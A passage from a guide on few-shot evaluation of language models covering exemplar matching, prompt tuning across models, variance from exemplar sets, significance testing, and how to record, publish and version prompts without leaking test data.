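The garage problem shows why the content can't match completely. A prose solution might read: "Three and a half hours count as 4. The 4 − 1 = 3 extra hours cost 3 × 2 = 6 dollars, so Ben pays 4 + 6 = 10 dollars." The program follows the same steps, but the 3, the 6 and the 10 don't appear in it. It also needs a name for each quantity, which is often unnecessary in prose. Adding the missing numbers to the program as comments would make the two solutions more alike, but the evaluated model might then write such comments and get them wrong.

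Matching the exemplars on one feature can also make them differ on another. If the program uses more tokens than the prose, shortening it to the same length may mean dropping a step. Keeping the steps the same and reporting the lengths is usually better, since a missing step changes what the model can learn from the exemplar.

An author who solves every problem in prose and then translates the solutions into programs may write awkward programs, so the author can write the program first for half of the problems. The checker should apply the same standard to both versions, and correcting one often means correcting the other.

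In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of step-by-step reasoning on scores in MedCalc-Bench, where a model calculates medical values from patient notes. They compared three prompts that asked for reasoning with three that didn't, and aimed to keep the instructions and examples the same. Qwen3 4B averaged 21.7% with reasoning and 8.7% without, while GPT-4o averaged 26.8% with reasoning and 19.9% without.

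The two zero-shot prompts weren't exactly matched, because the one with reasoning used a new template and the one without reasoning used the benchmark's original. The team had also tested the new template without reasoning, and Qwen3 4B scored 11.5% with it, compared with 4.7% with the original. Using the 11.5% score would raise the average without reasoning to about 11%. Reasoning would still appear to help Qwen a lot, but the measured gain would shrink from 13 points to about 11.

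When the formats are too different to match closely, the evaluator can run two comparisons. The first uses the same problems for both methods to estimate the effect of the format. The second gives each method the best exemplars found for it after the same amount of searching, which is closer to how a developer would use the method.

### One prompt for every model, or one for each

An evaluator comparing models faces the same choice between using one fixed prompt for all of them and tuning a prompt to each.

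A fixed prompt takes few resources, is easy to reproduce, and gives no model the benefit of extra tuning. It also favors models that work well without special wording. Aali and colleagues say that HELM, a large benchmark collection from Stanford, uses simple, generic prompts to encourage models that don't need "model-specific incantations". But any particular prompt may happen to suit some models better than others.

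In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025) argue for tuning the prompt when the goal is to choose a model for an application. Developers will adjust the prompt to the model they choose, so a ranking based on an untuned prompt may lead them to choose the wrong model. The team tested five models on three public benchmarks and five internal business datasets. One optimizer rewrote only the instructions, with GPT-4o critiquing each version. On the public benchmarks, the team also used a second optimizer, which chose exemplars.

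They measured how much the ranking changed with Kendall's tau. This is the number of model pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Five models form ten pairs, so if seven keep their order and three swap, tau is 0.4. A tau of 1 means an identical ranking and −1 a complete reversal. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Instructions tuned | Instructions and exemplars tuned |
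|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| OpenbookQA | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| MMLU | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average over all datasets tested | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The rankings before and after tuning were therefore only weakly related. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place, ahead of three commercial models and an open model with 123 billion parameters. Tuning may have mainly fixed answer-format problems on GSM8K, as it did in an example from another dataset.

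Some of the reshuffling is probably noise. Tuning the instructions reordered the models more on OpenbookQA than on almost any other dataset, although Sadjoli and colleagues say that tuning didn't seem to help there, where the models were already very good. You would expect this if closely matched models swapped ranks by chance. The team also didn't repeat the optimization, so one model may have had a luckier search than another. They kept the models' names confidential, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

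Aali and colleagues tested six models on seven HELM benchmarks. When each model used whichever of five prompts gave it the highest score, the rankings changed on five benchmarks. Choosing prompts by their test scores makes the best figures slightly too high.

Their results also suggest that a better fixed prompt brings most of the benefit of tuning. The average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 66.2% when every model got the same zero-shot prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, and 66.3% with two optimizers that searched for exemplars separately for each model. On MedCalc-Bench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 35.3% to 34.2% with the shared reasoning prompt. HELM's prompt had disadvantaged models that reason only when asked.

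Tuning can also go wrong when there are few validation questions. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the optimizers had only 35, so a measured accuracy of 65% had a standard error of about eight points. One optimizer's prompt for Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the test, compared with 64.7% for HELM's prompt and 68.5% for the shared reasoning prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changes when the evaluation budget is small. It recommends choosing by the lower end of each prompt's confidence interval, which favors prompts with reliably good scores over prompts that scored well by chance.

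Tuned prompts can also be used to game a comparison. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for tasks such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the ranking noticeably.

A fixed set of prompts that everyone uses is the better default for research on models in general. When choosing a model for a product, it makes sense to tune the prompts for each model if every model gets the same search budget and the final test uses new questions.

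### Crossing exemplar sets with methods

The evaluator needs several exemplar sets to find out whether a method's gain depends on its exemplars. In a crossed design, both methods use every set and answer every test question. Each set contains the same problems written in each method's format.

Suppose an evaluator compares prose and programs with five sets on 1,000 questions and gets these accuracies, in percent:

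| Exemplar set | Prose | Programs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 79 | +5 |
| 2 | 77 | 78 | +1 |
| 3 | 79 | 78 | −1 |
| 4 | 73 | 77 | +4 |
| 5 | 76 | 77 | +1 |

The average difference is 2 points. The squared distances of the five differences from that average add up to 24. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of sets, gives a variance of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.45. With five sets, the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.776 from the *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of sets:

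$$2 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{2.45}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 2 \pm 3.0$$

The interval runs from about −1 to 5. Programs may be better, but these results are also compatible with no difference. An evaluator who tried only the first set would have reported a gain of 5 points.

Each difference also compares the same set in two formats, and this pairing removes whatever makes a set good or bad for both methods. Without it, an evaluator who compared the programs from set 1 with the prose from set 4 would find a gain of 6 points, while comparing the programs from set 4 with the prose from set 3 would show a loss of 2. The same distinction appears in generalizability theory, a branch of statistics for separating sources of error in measurements. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that conditions shifting every score equally affect the absolute scores but not their order.

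### Separate variance for sets and questions

The interval above allows for other exemplar sets but treats the 1,000 questions as fixed. To allow for other questions too, the evaluator needs the results for individual questions. Write $d_{si}$ for the difference on question $i$ with set $s$. It is 1 if only the program method is right, −1 if only the prose method is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. This difference has four parts:

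$$d_{si} = \delta + a_s + b_i + e_{si}$$

Here $\delta$ is the general advantage of programs, $a_s$ is the extra advantage they have with set $s$, and $b_i$ is the extra advantage they have on question $i$. The last term, $e_{si}$, is whatever is particular to that set and question together. With $S$ sets and $N$ questions, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{SN}$$

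More questions reduce the last two terms but leave the first unchanged. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer formula of the same kind for evaluations that vary prompts, questions and judging models. In one of its simulations, three language models judged pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, using five versions of the prompt. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one prompt and one judge did reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all the prompts and judges only 78% of the time. The extra data narrowed the intervals around the result for that one setup, which differed from the overall average.

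In the example, suppose $\sigma_e^2/N$ is 1 and $\sigma_b^2/N$ is 0.4, both in squared percentage points. The observed variance of 6 between sets includes the 1 from $\sigma_e^2/N$, so the sets themselves account for 5. The variance of the average is then 5/5 + 0.4 + 1/5 = 1.6, which gives a standard error of 1.26 points, compared with 1.10 when the questions are fixed. With unlimited questions, the standard error would still be 1 point.

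Standard statistical software can estimate these parts with a crossed random-effects model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes a short version in R. But five sets give only a rough estimate of how much sets vary. In the example, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 7 points.

### McNemar's test

Many studies test the difference between two prompts with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the two disagree. If the prompts are equally good, each should win about half of these. Write $b$ for the number of questions that only programs get right and $c$ for the number that only prose gets right. The test statistic is

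$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. An exact version calculates the probability directly, as for coin tosses, and is better when there are few disagreements.

Suppose that with the first exemplar set, only programs are right on 95 questions and only prose is right on 45. The statistic is 50² / 140 = 17.9, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. If the two methods also disagreed on 140 questions with each of the other sets, set 4 would show a clearly significant gain and the other three would show no significant difference.

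The result for set 1 shows that, with those exact exemplars, programs would very probably beat prose on new questions of the same kind. But the test treats the exemplars as fixed, so a tiny probability doesn't show how programs would do with other exemplars. The result is enough for a developer who plans to use that exact prompt, but not for a researcher who wants to claim that programs are better in general.

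Adding up the disagreements from all five sets doesn't solve the problem. The resulting statistic, 100² / 700 = 14.3, overstates the evidence because it counts 1,000 questions as if they were 5,000 and still ignores the variation between sets. Aali and colleagues pooled answers in a similar way, across six models that had answered the same questions, so their significance levels are probably too favorable. The gain from reasoning is large enough, though, that their conclusion is unlikely to change.

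The test also assumes that the evaluator didn't choose the prompt using the same questions. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) searched for the best wording of the instructions for four OpenAI models on ten tasks. The best wording performed significantly differently from the original in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task. Since they searched and tested on the same small sets of questions, some of those differences may be due to luck.

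Some published intervals account for even fewer sources of variation. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, the intervals reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks. They don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also accounted for variation between tasks and between the programs that connect models to the command line, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

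### Evaluating with many prompts

Mizrahi and colleagues made the best-known case for using many prompts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the results by hand and kept about 175 to 240 versions per task. They tested up to 16 open models on 100 questions with each version. For 15 of the tasks, they found two versions that produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. These were the worst of thousands of possible pairs, but the rankings also agreed only weakly across all versions on the ten simplest language tasks.

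The rankings agreed more closely on the other 15 tasks, which came from BIG-Bench Hard. The team had added an example of the answer format to those prompts, which may have helped, but the tasks were also different. The team didn't study few-shot prompting itself.

They recommend the average over prompts for general claims about a model, and the maximum for a developer who will choose one prompt and keep it. The two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B reached 74% with their best instructions but averaged only 17% and 15%. The average over exemplar sets is the natural choice for a claim that one method is generally better than another.

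Testing every prompt on every question quickly becomes expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost by testing only a small share of the combinations and estimating the rest. In the simplest version of their method, each template $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$. The probability of a correct answer is

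$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

A template that does well on a few hard questions will probably also do well on easier ones it hasn't been tested on. On MMLU, the method estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with about as much computation as testing two templates in full. Typical scores were easier to estimate than the best and worst ones.

The same approach could work for exemplar sets, but its simple version assumes that a better set helps on all questions. Different exemplars often change which questions a model gets right while barely changing the total, so an evaluator should check the estimates against a few complete runs.

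Using many prompts isn't always necessary. Polo and colleagues found fairly small differences between templates in the overall MMLU scores of 15 models, although most models varied by about ten points within a single subject. In Messing's MMLU experiment, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and variation between questions mattered far more. He got the lowest error for a given budget by adding questions first, then adding prompts once he ran out of questions. Asking each question three times with the same prompt was the worst use of the budget.

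That experiment left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Many of the responses to it were cut off before giving an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. An evaluator should therefore fix scoring faults before deciding how many prompts to use.

### How many exemplar sets

The evaluator can spread several sets over the test questions instead of running every set on all of them. Each question then uses one set, with both methods. The table applies the variances from the worked example to five designs:

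| Design | Responses | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 set, 1,000 questions | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| 5 sets, 200 different questions each | 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 20 sets, 50 different questions each | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 5 sets, all 1,000 questions each | 10,000 | 1.3 |
| 10 sets, all 1,000 questions each | 20,000 | 1.0 |

Dividing the questions among 20 example sets is about as precise as running five sets on every question, and it needs a fifth as many responses. The evaluator should assign questions to sets at random. Because each set has its own questions, the simple interval based on the differences between sets then covers variation from both the example sets and the questions.

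The main drawback of this design is the work of writing and checking the exemplars. Twenty sets of eight problems in two formats require 320 solutions, compared with 80 for five sets. Drawing many sets from a small pool saves work, but the sets then overlap and vary less than independent ones would. Chen and colleagues tested their method's sensitivity with random draws from 20 exemplars. Two draws of eight from such a pool share about three exemplars on average, which may partly explain why their scores became steadier with longer prompts.

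The number of sets needed depends on how much the difference between the methods varies. With the standard deviation of 2.45 points from the example, the 95% interval extends about 6 points either side of the average with three sets, 3 points with five, 1.8 with ten and 1.1 with 20. If the average gain stayed at 2 points, ten sets would therefore be enough to confirm it. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, five sets would be enough.

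A reasonable plan is to start with five sets and use the spread of their results to estimate how many more to write. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to evaluating language models in software engineering, similarly recommends repeating runs until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the budget runs out. The evaluator should choose the interval's target width before seeing the results, because stopping as soon as the interval excludes zero would make a chance difference more likely to pass for a real one.

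## Recording and publishing the prompt

Another team needs the exact prompt to repeat a few-shot evaluation, and it needs to know how the exemplars were made to judge their quality. Many papers leave out the prompt, and nobody seems to have counted how many explain who wrote and checked the exemplars.

### What to record

| Item | Errors a reader can find with it |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, exactly as the model received it | A stray space, a missing exemplar, or a layout that differs from the paper's description |
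| Source of the problems and the rule for choosing them | Test questions in the prompt, or a selection of unusually easy problems |
| Author model and exact version | One of the compared models wrote the exemplars |
| Drafting prompt and sampling settings | The author model saw the answers and may have argued backwards from them |
| Numbers of drafts written, rejected and edited | Filtering that removed the hard problems, or a set that is mostly the checker's work |
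| Checker's qualifications and instructions | A check of final answers only, or a checker who doesn't know the subject |
| Changes to names and comments | A name that stopped matching its value, or one method getting tidier code than another |
| Exemplar order | Several identical answers in a row |
| Template | Labels that differ between the exemplars and the test question |
| Extraction code and its failure rate for each model | Correct answers marked wrong |
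| Prompts tried and dropped, with their scores | A prompt that won by luck, or more tuning for one model than for another |

The full prompt is the most useful item to publish, because readers can recover the template and the order of the examples from it. The report should also list the version, settings, provider and query dates for each evaluated model.

The evaluator should also save every draft and response, because they may be impossible to reproduce. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in one study were no longer available by August 17, 2026. Saved data can also help evaluators check their own claims. The paper's team audited seven of their claims and assumptions and found strong support for only one, and they found every failure without collecting new data.

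*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how models describe themselves, documents its queries thoroughly, listing each model's exact name at the provider, the query dates and the full prompts. Providers change their models, so the study's saved measurements are the reference for anyone checking its numbers.

### A completed record

This invented record describes eight word problems with Python solutions, used to compare models M and N:

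```
EXEMPLAR SET: word-problems-8, version 1.0.0, 12 October 2026

Prompt:      prompt.txt, exactly as sent, in one user message.
Problems:    8 of 1,939 training questions (2,000 minus 61
             near-copies of test questions). Random draw, seed 7:
             two problems each with 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps, all
             answers different. No replacements.
Author:      Model A, snapshot 2026-08-14, queried 5 October.
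             Not one of the evaluated models.
Drafting:    drafting.txt. Question only, without the answer.
             Temperature 0.7, up to 3 drafts per question.
Drafts:      13 written. 4 had wrong answers. The checker rejected
             1 with a right answer but invalid reasoning, accepted
             6 unchanged and edited 2. All are in drafts.json.
Checker:     One former mathematics teacher who writes Python.
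             Solved each problem before reading the draft, then
             followed checks.txt. Found 8 of 10 planted errors.
             No second reader.
Names and    Problem 5: renamed "h" to "hours_charged" and added
comments:    a comment that part of an hour counts as a full hour.
             Problem 3: deleted a false comment about rounding.
Order:       5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6, 4 (shuffled, seed 11).
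Template:    template.txt. Labels "Problem:" and "Solution:",
             blank line between exemplars.
Extraction:  extract.py, commit 4e1c9a2. Runs the program and reads
             "answer". No result in 1.1% of M's test responses and
             1.4% of N's.
Dropped:     Four other exemplar sets: 76 to 79% on 250 development
             questions (this set: 78%, kept because drawn first).
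             No exemplars: 71%. A template without an instruction:
             no result in 9% of responses. All trials used model M.
Test runs:   runs.json. Versions, providers, dates, settings and
             all responses for M and N.
```

An evaluator who uses several exemplar sets needs a record like this for each one.

If a paper says only that "exemplars were generated and verified", that could describe this procedure or a script that compared the final answers with the key. The script would have accepted the draft with the invalid reasoning. With the error rates assumed earlier, a set of eight has a 57% chance of containing an error if nobody checks it and a 15% chance after a fairly good check, and readers can't tell which figure is closer to the risk for the paper's prompt.

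The sentence also omits which model wrote the exemplars. If model M had written them, it might have had an advantage over N, and a reader would have no reason to suspect this advantage.

The full record also shows that all the trial runs used model M, so the evaluator chose a template that works for M without knowing how well it works for N. A reader who notices this weakness can run N with the other template.

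When space is short, two sentences can cover the main facts: "Model A (snapshot 2026-08-14) drafted eight solutions from the questions alone. A former mathematics teacher read every draft with a correct answer, rejected one and edited two." The rest can go in a file with a permanent link.

### How often papers publish their prompts

Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, examined 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences. They also asked members of the conferences' program committees what a paper must report, and analyzed 89 responses. The table gives both results, in percent:

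| Item | Papers that report it | Reviewers who call it essential |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92.3 | 97.8 |
| Exact version of the model | 16.4 | 82.0 |
| Exact prompts | 57.7 | 68.5 |
| How the team refined the prompts | 45.5 | 29.2 |

The paper's text gives a higher figure for exact prompts, 69.6%, which apparently includes papers that printed only some of them.

Even the lower figure probably overstates how many papers publish their exemplars. Korn and colleagues allowed placeholders, so a paper could count as giving its exact prompt if it printed the template with a gap for the exemplars. They print one of their own prompts this way, with a short description in place of its four examples.

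Most of these papers probably date from mid-2024 or earlier, and reporting may have improved since. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that the share of papers reporting their generation settings rose from 31.2% in 2023 to 57.8% in 2025. It also found expired links to supplementary material in nine of its 177 papers, so a personal web page isn't a reliable place to publish a prompt.

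Reporting of benchmark scores for individual models looks worse. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models into one database. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or the temperature, was missing. When a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, none of the developers' reports included the settings, compared with 16.6% of the outside ones.

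Some of those settings may be in a paper or code repository that the database doesn't cover, so 96.5% probably overestimates the share that was never published. But a reader who has only the score still doesn't have the settings. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

### OLMES

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, created a standard for evaluating base models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They were responding to scores that looked comparable but weren't. Two sources had reported results for "25-shot ARC-Challenge":

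| Source | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Meta's model card | 67.6 | 78.6 |

The gap between the two models is 0.8 points in the first row and 11 in the second. The leaderboard calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer's text, without listing the options in the prompt. Meta listed the options with letters and had the model choose a letter. Both used 25 shots, so the label "25-shot" didn't distinguish the two methods.

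OLMES fixes five exemplars for each benchmark. The team picked them by hand from the training set and balanced the correct answers to avoid, for example, a prompt with four A's and one B. The standard also sets the exact layout, including a space before each option letter, because many models would otherwise process the letter differently in the options and in the answer. When a benchmark has more than 1,500 questions, OLMES uses a sample of 1,000 drawn with a published random seed. The prompts, exemplars and code are all public.

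A second team can rebuild an OLMES prompt exactly. It may still get slightly different scores, because the hardware and the number of questions processed at once can change which option the model picks when two are nearly tied.

The standard covers only part of the work described here. Its exemplars have no rationales, so it doesn't need to record which model wrote the reasoning or whether anyone checked it. Gu and colleagues leave chain-of-thought prompting and answer extraction to future work.

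### Task files in lm-evaluation-harness

The Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-evaluation-harness) is a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks. Each task has a configuration file that specifies the dataset, the template, the exemplars or the rule for drawing them, and the extraction rule. The file has a version number, which the maintainers are supposed to raise when a change affects scores. The program prints this number next to the results, so a reader can see when two scores come from different versions of a task.

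*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends publishing code, exact prompts and model outputs. The task version alone isn't enough to reproduce a score, because other software can also change the score. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open multilingual models, gives the random seed and the versions of the main software libraries. The Salamandra team avoided vLLM, a program for running models quickly, after confirming a warning from the evaluation harness's developers that vLLM changes some scores.

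A task file contains only the finished exemplars, so an evaluator who uses one should store the record of how the exemplars were drafted and checked next to it, with the same version number.

### Official guidance

*Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates, and settings for generation and scoring. It also recommends recording which settings evaluators tried, which they dropped and why they chose the final ones. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed the document in July 2026 as their first joint guidance on automated evaluation. It notes that the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible.

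This guidance covers most of the second half of the record above, from the template to the dropped prompts. It has no specific advice on exemplars, so an evaluator could follow it closely without reporting who wrote the solutions or how they were checked.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on January 30, 2026. Its practices are preliminary and voluntary, and one of its three parts covers analyzing and reporting results. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not making claims beyond what a benchmark measures. Public comments closed on March 31, but as of early December NIST doesn't appear to have announced a final version.

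### Publishing exemplars without leaking the test

Anything an evaluator publishes may end up in the training data of later models. If that data includes the test questions and answers, the models' scores no longer measure how well they handle new questions.

Publishing exemplars is less risky than publishing test questions, because nobody scores a model on the exemplars. If they come from a public training set, the questions are already available and only the solutions are new, so the evaluator should usually publish everything. The risk is greater when the exemplars come from a private collection whose test questions closely resemble them. Later models could also learn the template from a published prompt and so need the exemplars less than older models did.

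Publishing the saved responses is riskier than publishing the exemplars, because a full log contains every test question and many correct answers. An evaluator with a private test should therefore publish the prompt up to the point where the test question begins and withhold the complete logs.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends openness by default but accepts that evaluators have to withhold some material. It suggests keeping part of a benchmark private, but cautions that this substantially reduces the risk only if the private part is large. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation program uses private material, testing models on blind data that isn't meant for training, according to Defense One (2026).

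An evaluator could publish one exemplar set and keep four similar ones private. If newer models gain more from the published set than from the private ones, and older models don't, the published set has probably entered the newer models' training data.

Four other measures help when the evaluator can't publish the whole prompt:

- **A hash.** This is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing a single character changes it completely. If the evaluator publishes the hash with the results and releases the prompt later, readers can confirm that the text is the same. They can't confirm that the evaluator really used it, or judge its quality in the meantime. If someone could guess the text, the evaluator should add a long random string to the file before calculating the hash, and release the string with the prompt.

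- **Delayed release.** The evaluator can publish the prompt once the test is no longer in use. By then the evaluated models may be gone too, so readers would be able to inspect the prompt but not repeat the measurement. Saved responses partly make up for this.

- **Access for reviewers.** ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers of the tested system, who can each receive different amounts of detail. A reviewer with the full prompt can find a wrong solution or a leaked question, but everyone else has to trust the reviewer. Reviewers should also avoid pasting private questions into an online service that may keep them.

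- **A canary string.** This is a unique piece of text that helps people detect whether a file has entered a model's training data. It belongs in the published file but outside the prompt itself, since adding it to the prompt would change what the evaluated model reads.

### Correcting an exemplar later

Suppose someone finds a wrong step in the solution to problem 3 after the evaluator has published scores for several models. If the evaluator corrects the file but keeps its name, readers won't know that later scores come from a different prompt.

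The international guidance recommends version numbers with three parts. The first changes when the design changes significantly, the second with additions or adjustments, and the third with bug fixes. Under this scheme, correcting one step in an example solution looks like a bug fix, so version 1.0.0 would become 1.0.1. That would wrongly suggest that the old and new scores are comparable. For exemplar sets, it is safer to change the first number whenever the scoring or the text sent to the model changes. The third number can then be used for corrections to the record, such as fixing a misspelled file name.

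The corrected set therefore becomes version 2.0.0. The evaluator keeps version 1.0.0 available, describes the error and reruns every model that still exists. Rescoring the saved responses is enough after a correction to the extraction code, but not here, because the models generated those responses from a prompt that contained the old exemplar.

Suppose the results on 1,000 test questions are these, in percent:

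| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 82.0 | 82.6 | +0.6 |
| N | 78.5 | 80.9 | +2.4 |
| K, no longer available | 80.1 | – | – |

K's score should stay in the version 1 table, and the version 2 table should leave K out, because K's version 2 score can't be estimated reliably from its old one. Adding the average change of 1.5 points to the old score would give 81.6 and put K ahead of N, but adding M's smaller change would give 80.7 and put K just behind N. Chance makes the estimate even less reliable, because at the rate of disagreement used earlier, the difference in score between two equally good prompts would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on this test.

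If the error turns up in the middle of a comparison, the evaluator can either restart with the corrected set or finish with the old one and report the error. Finishing keeps the prompt the same for every model, but the error may hurt some models or methods more than others. The evaluator can check this roughly by rerunning two or three of them with the corrected exemplar. If their order changes or the gaps between their scores shift by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should restart.
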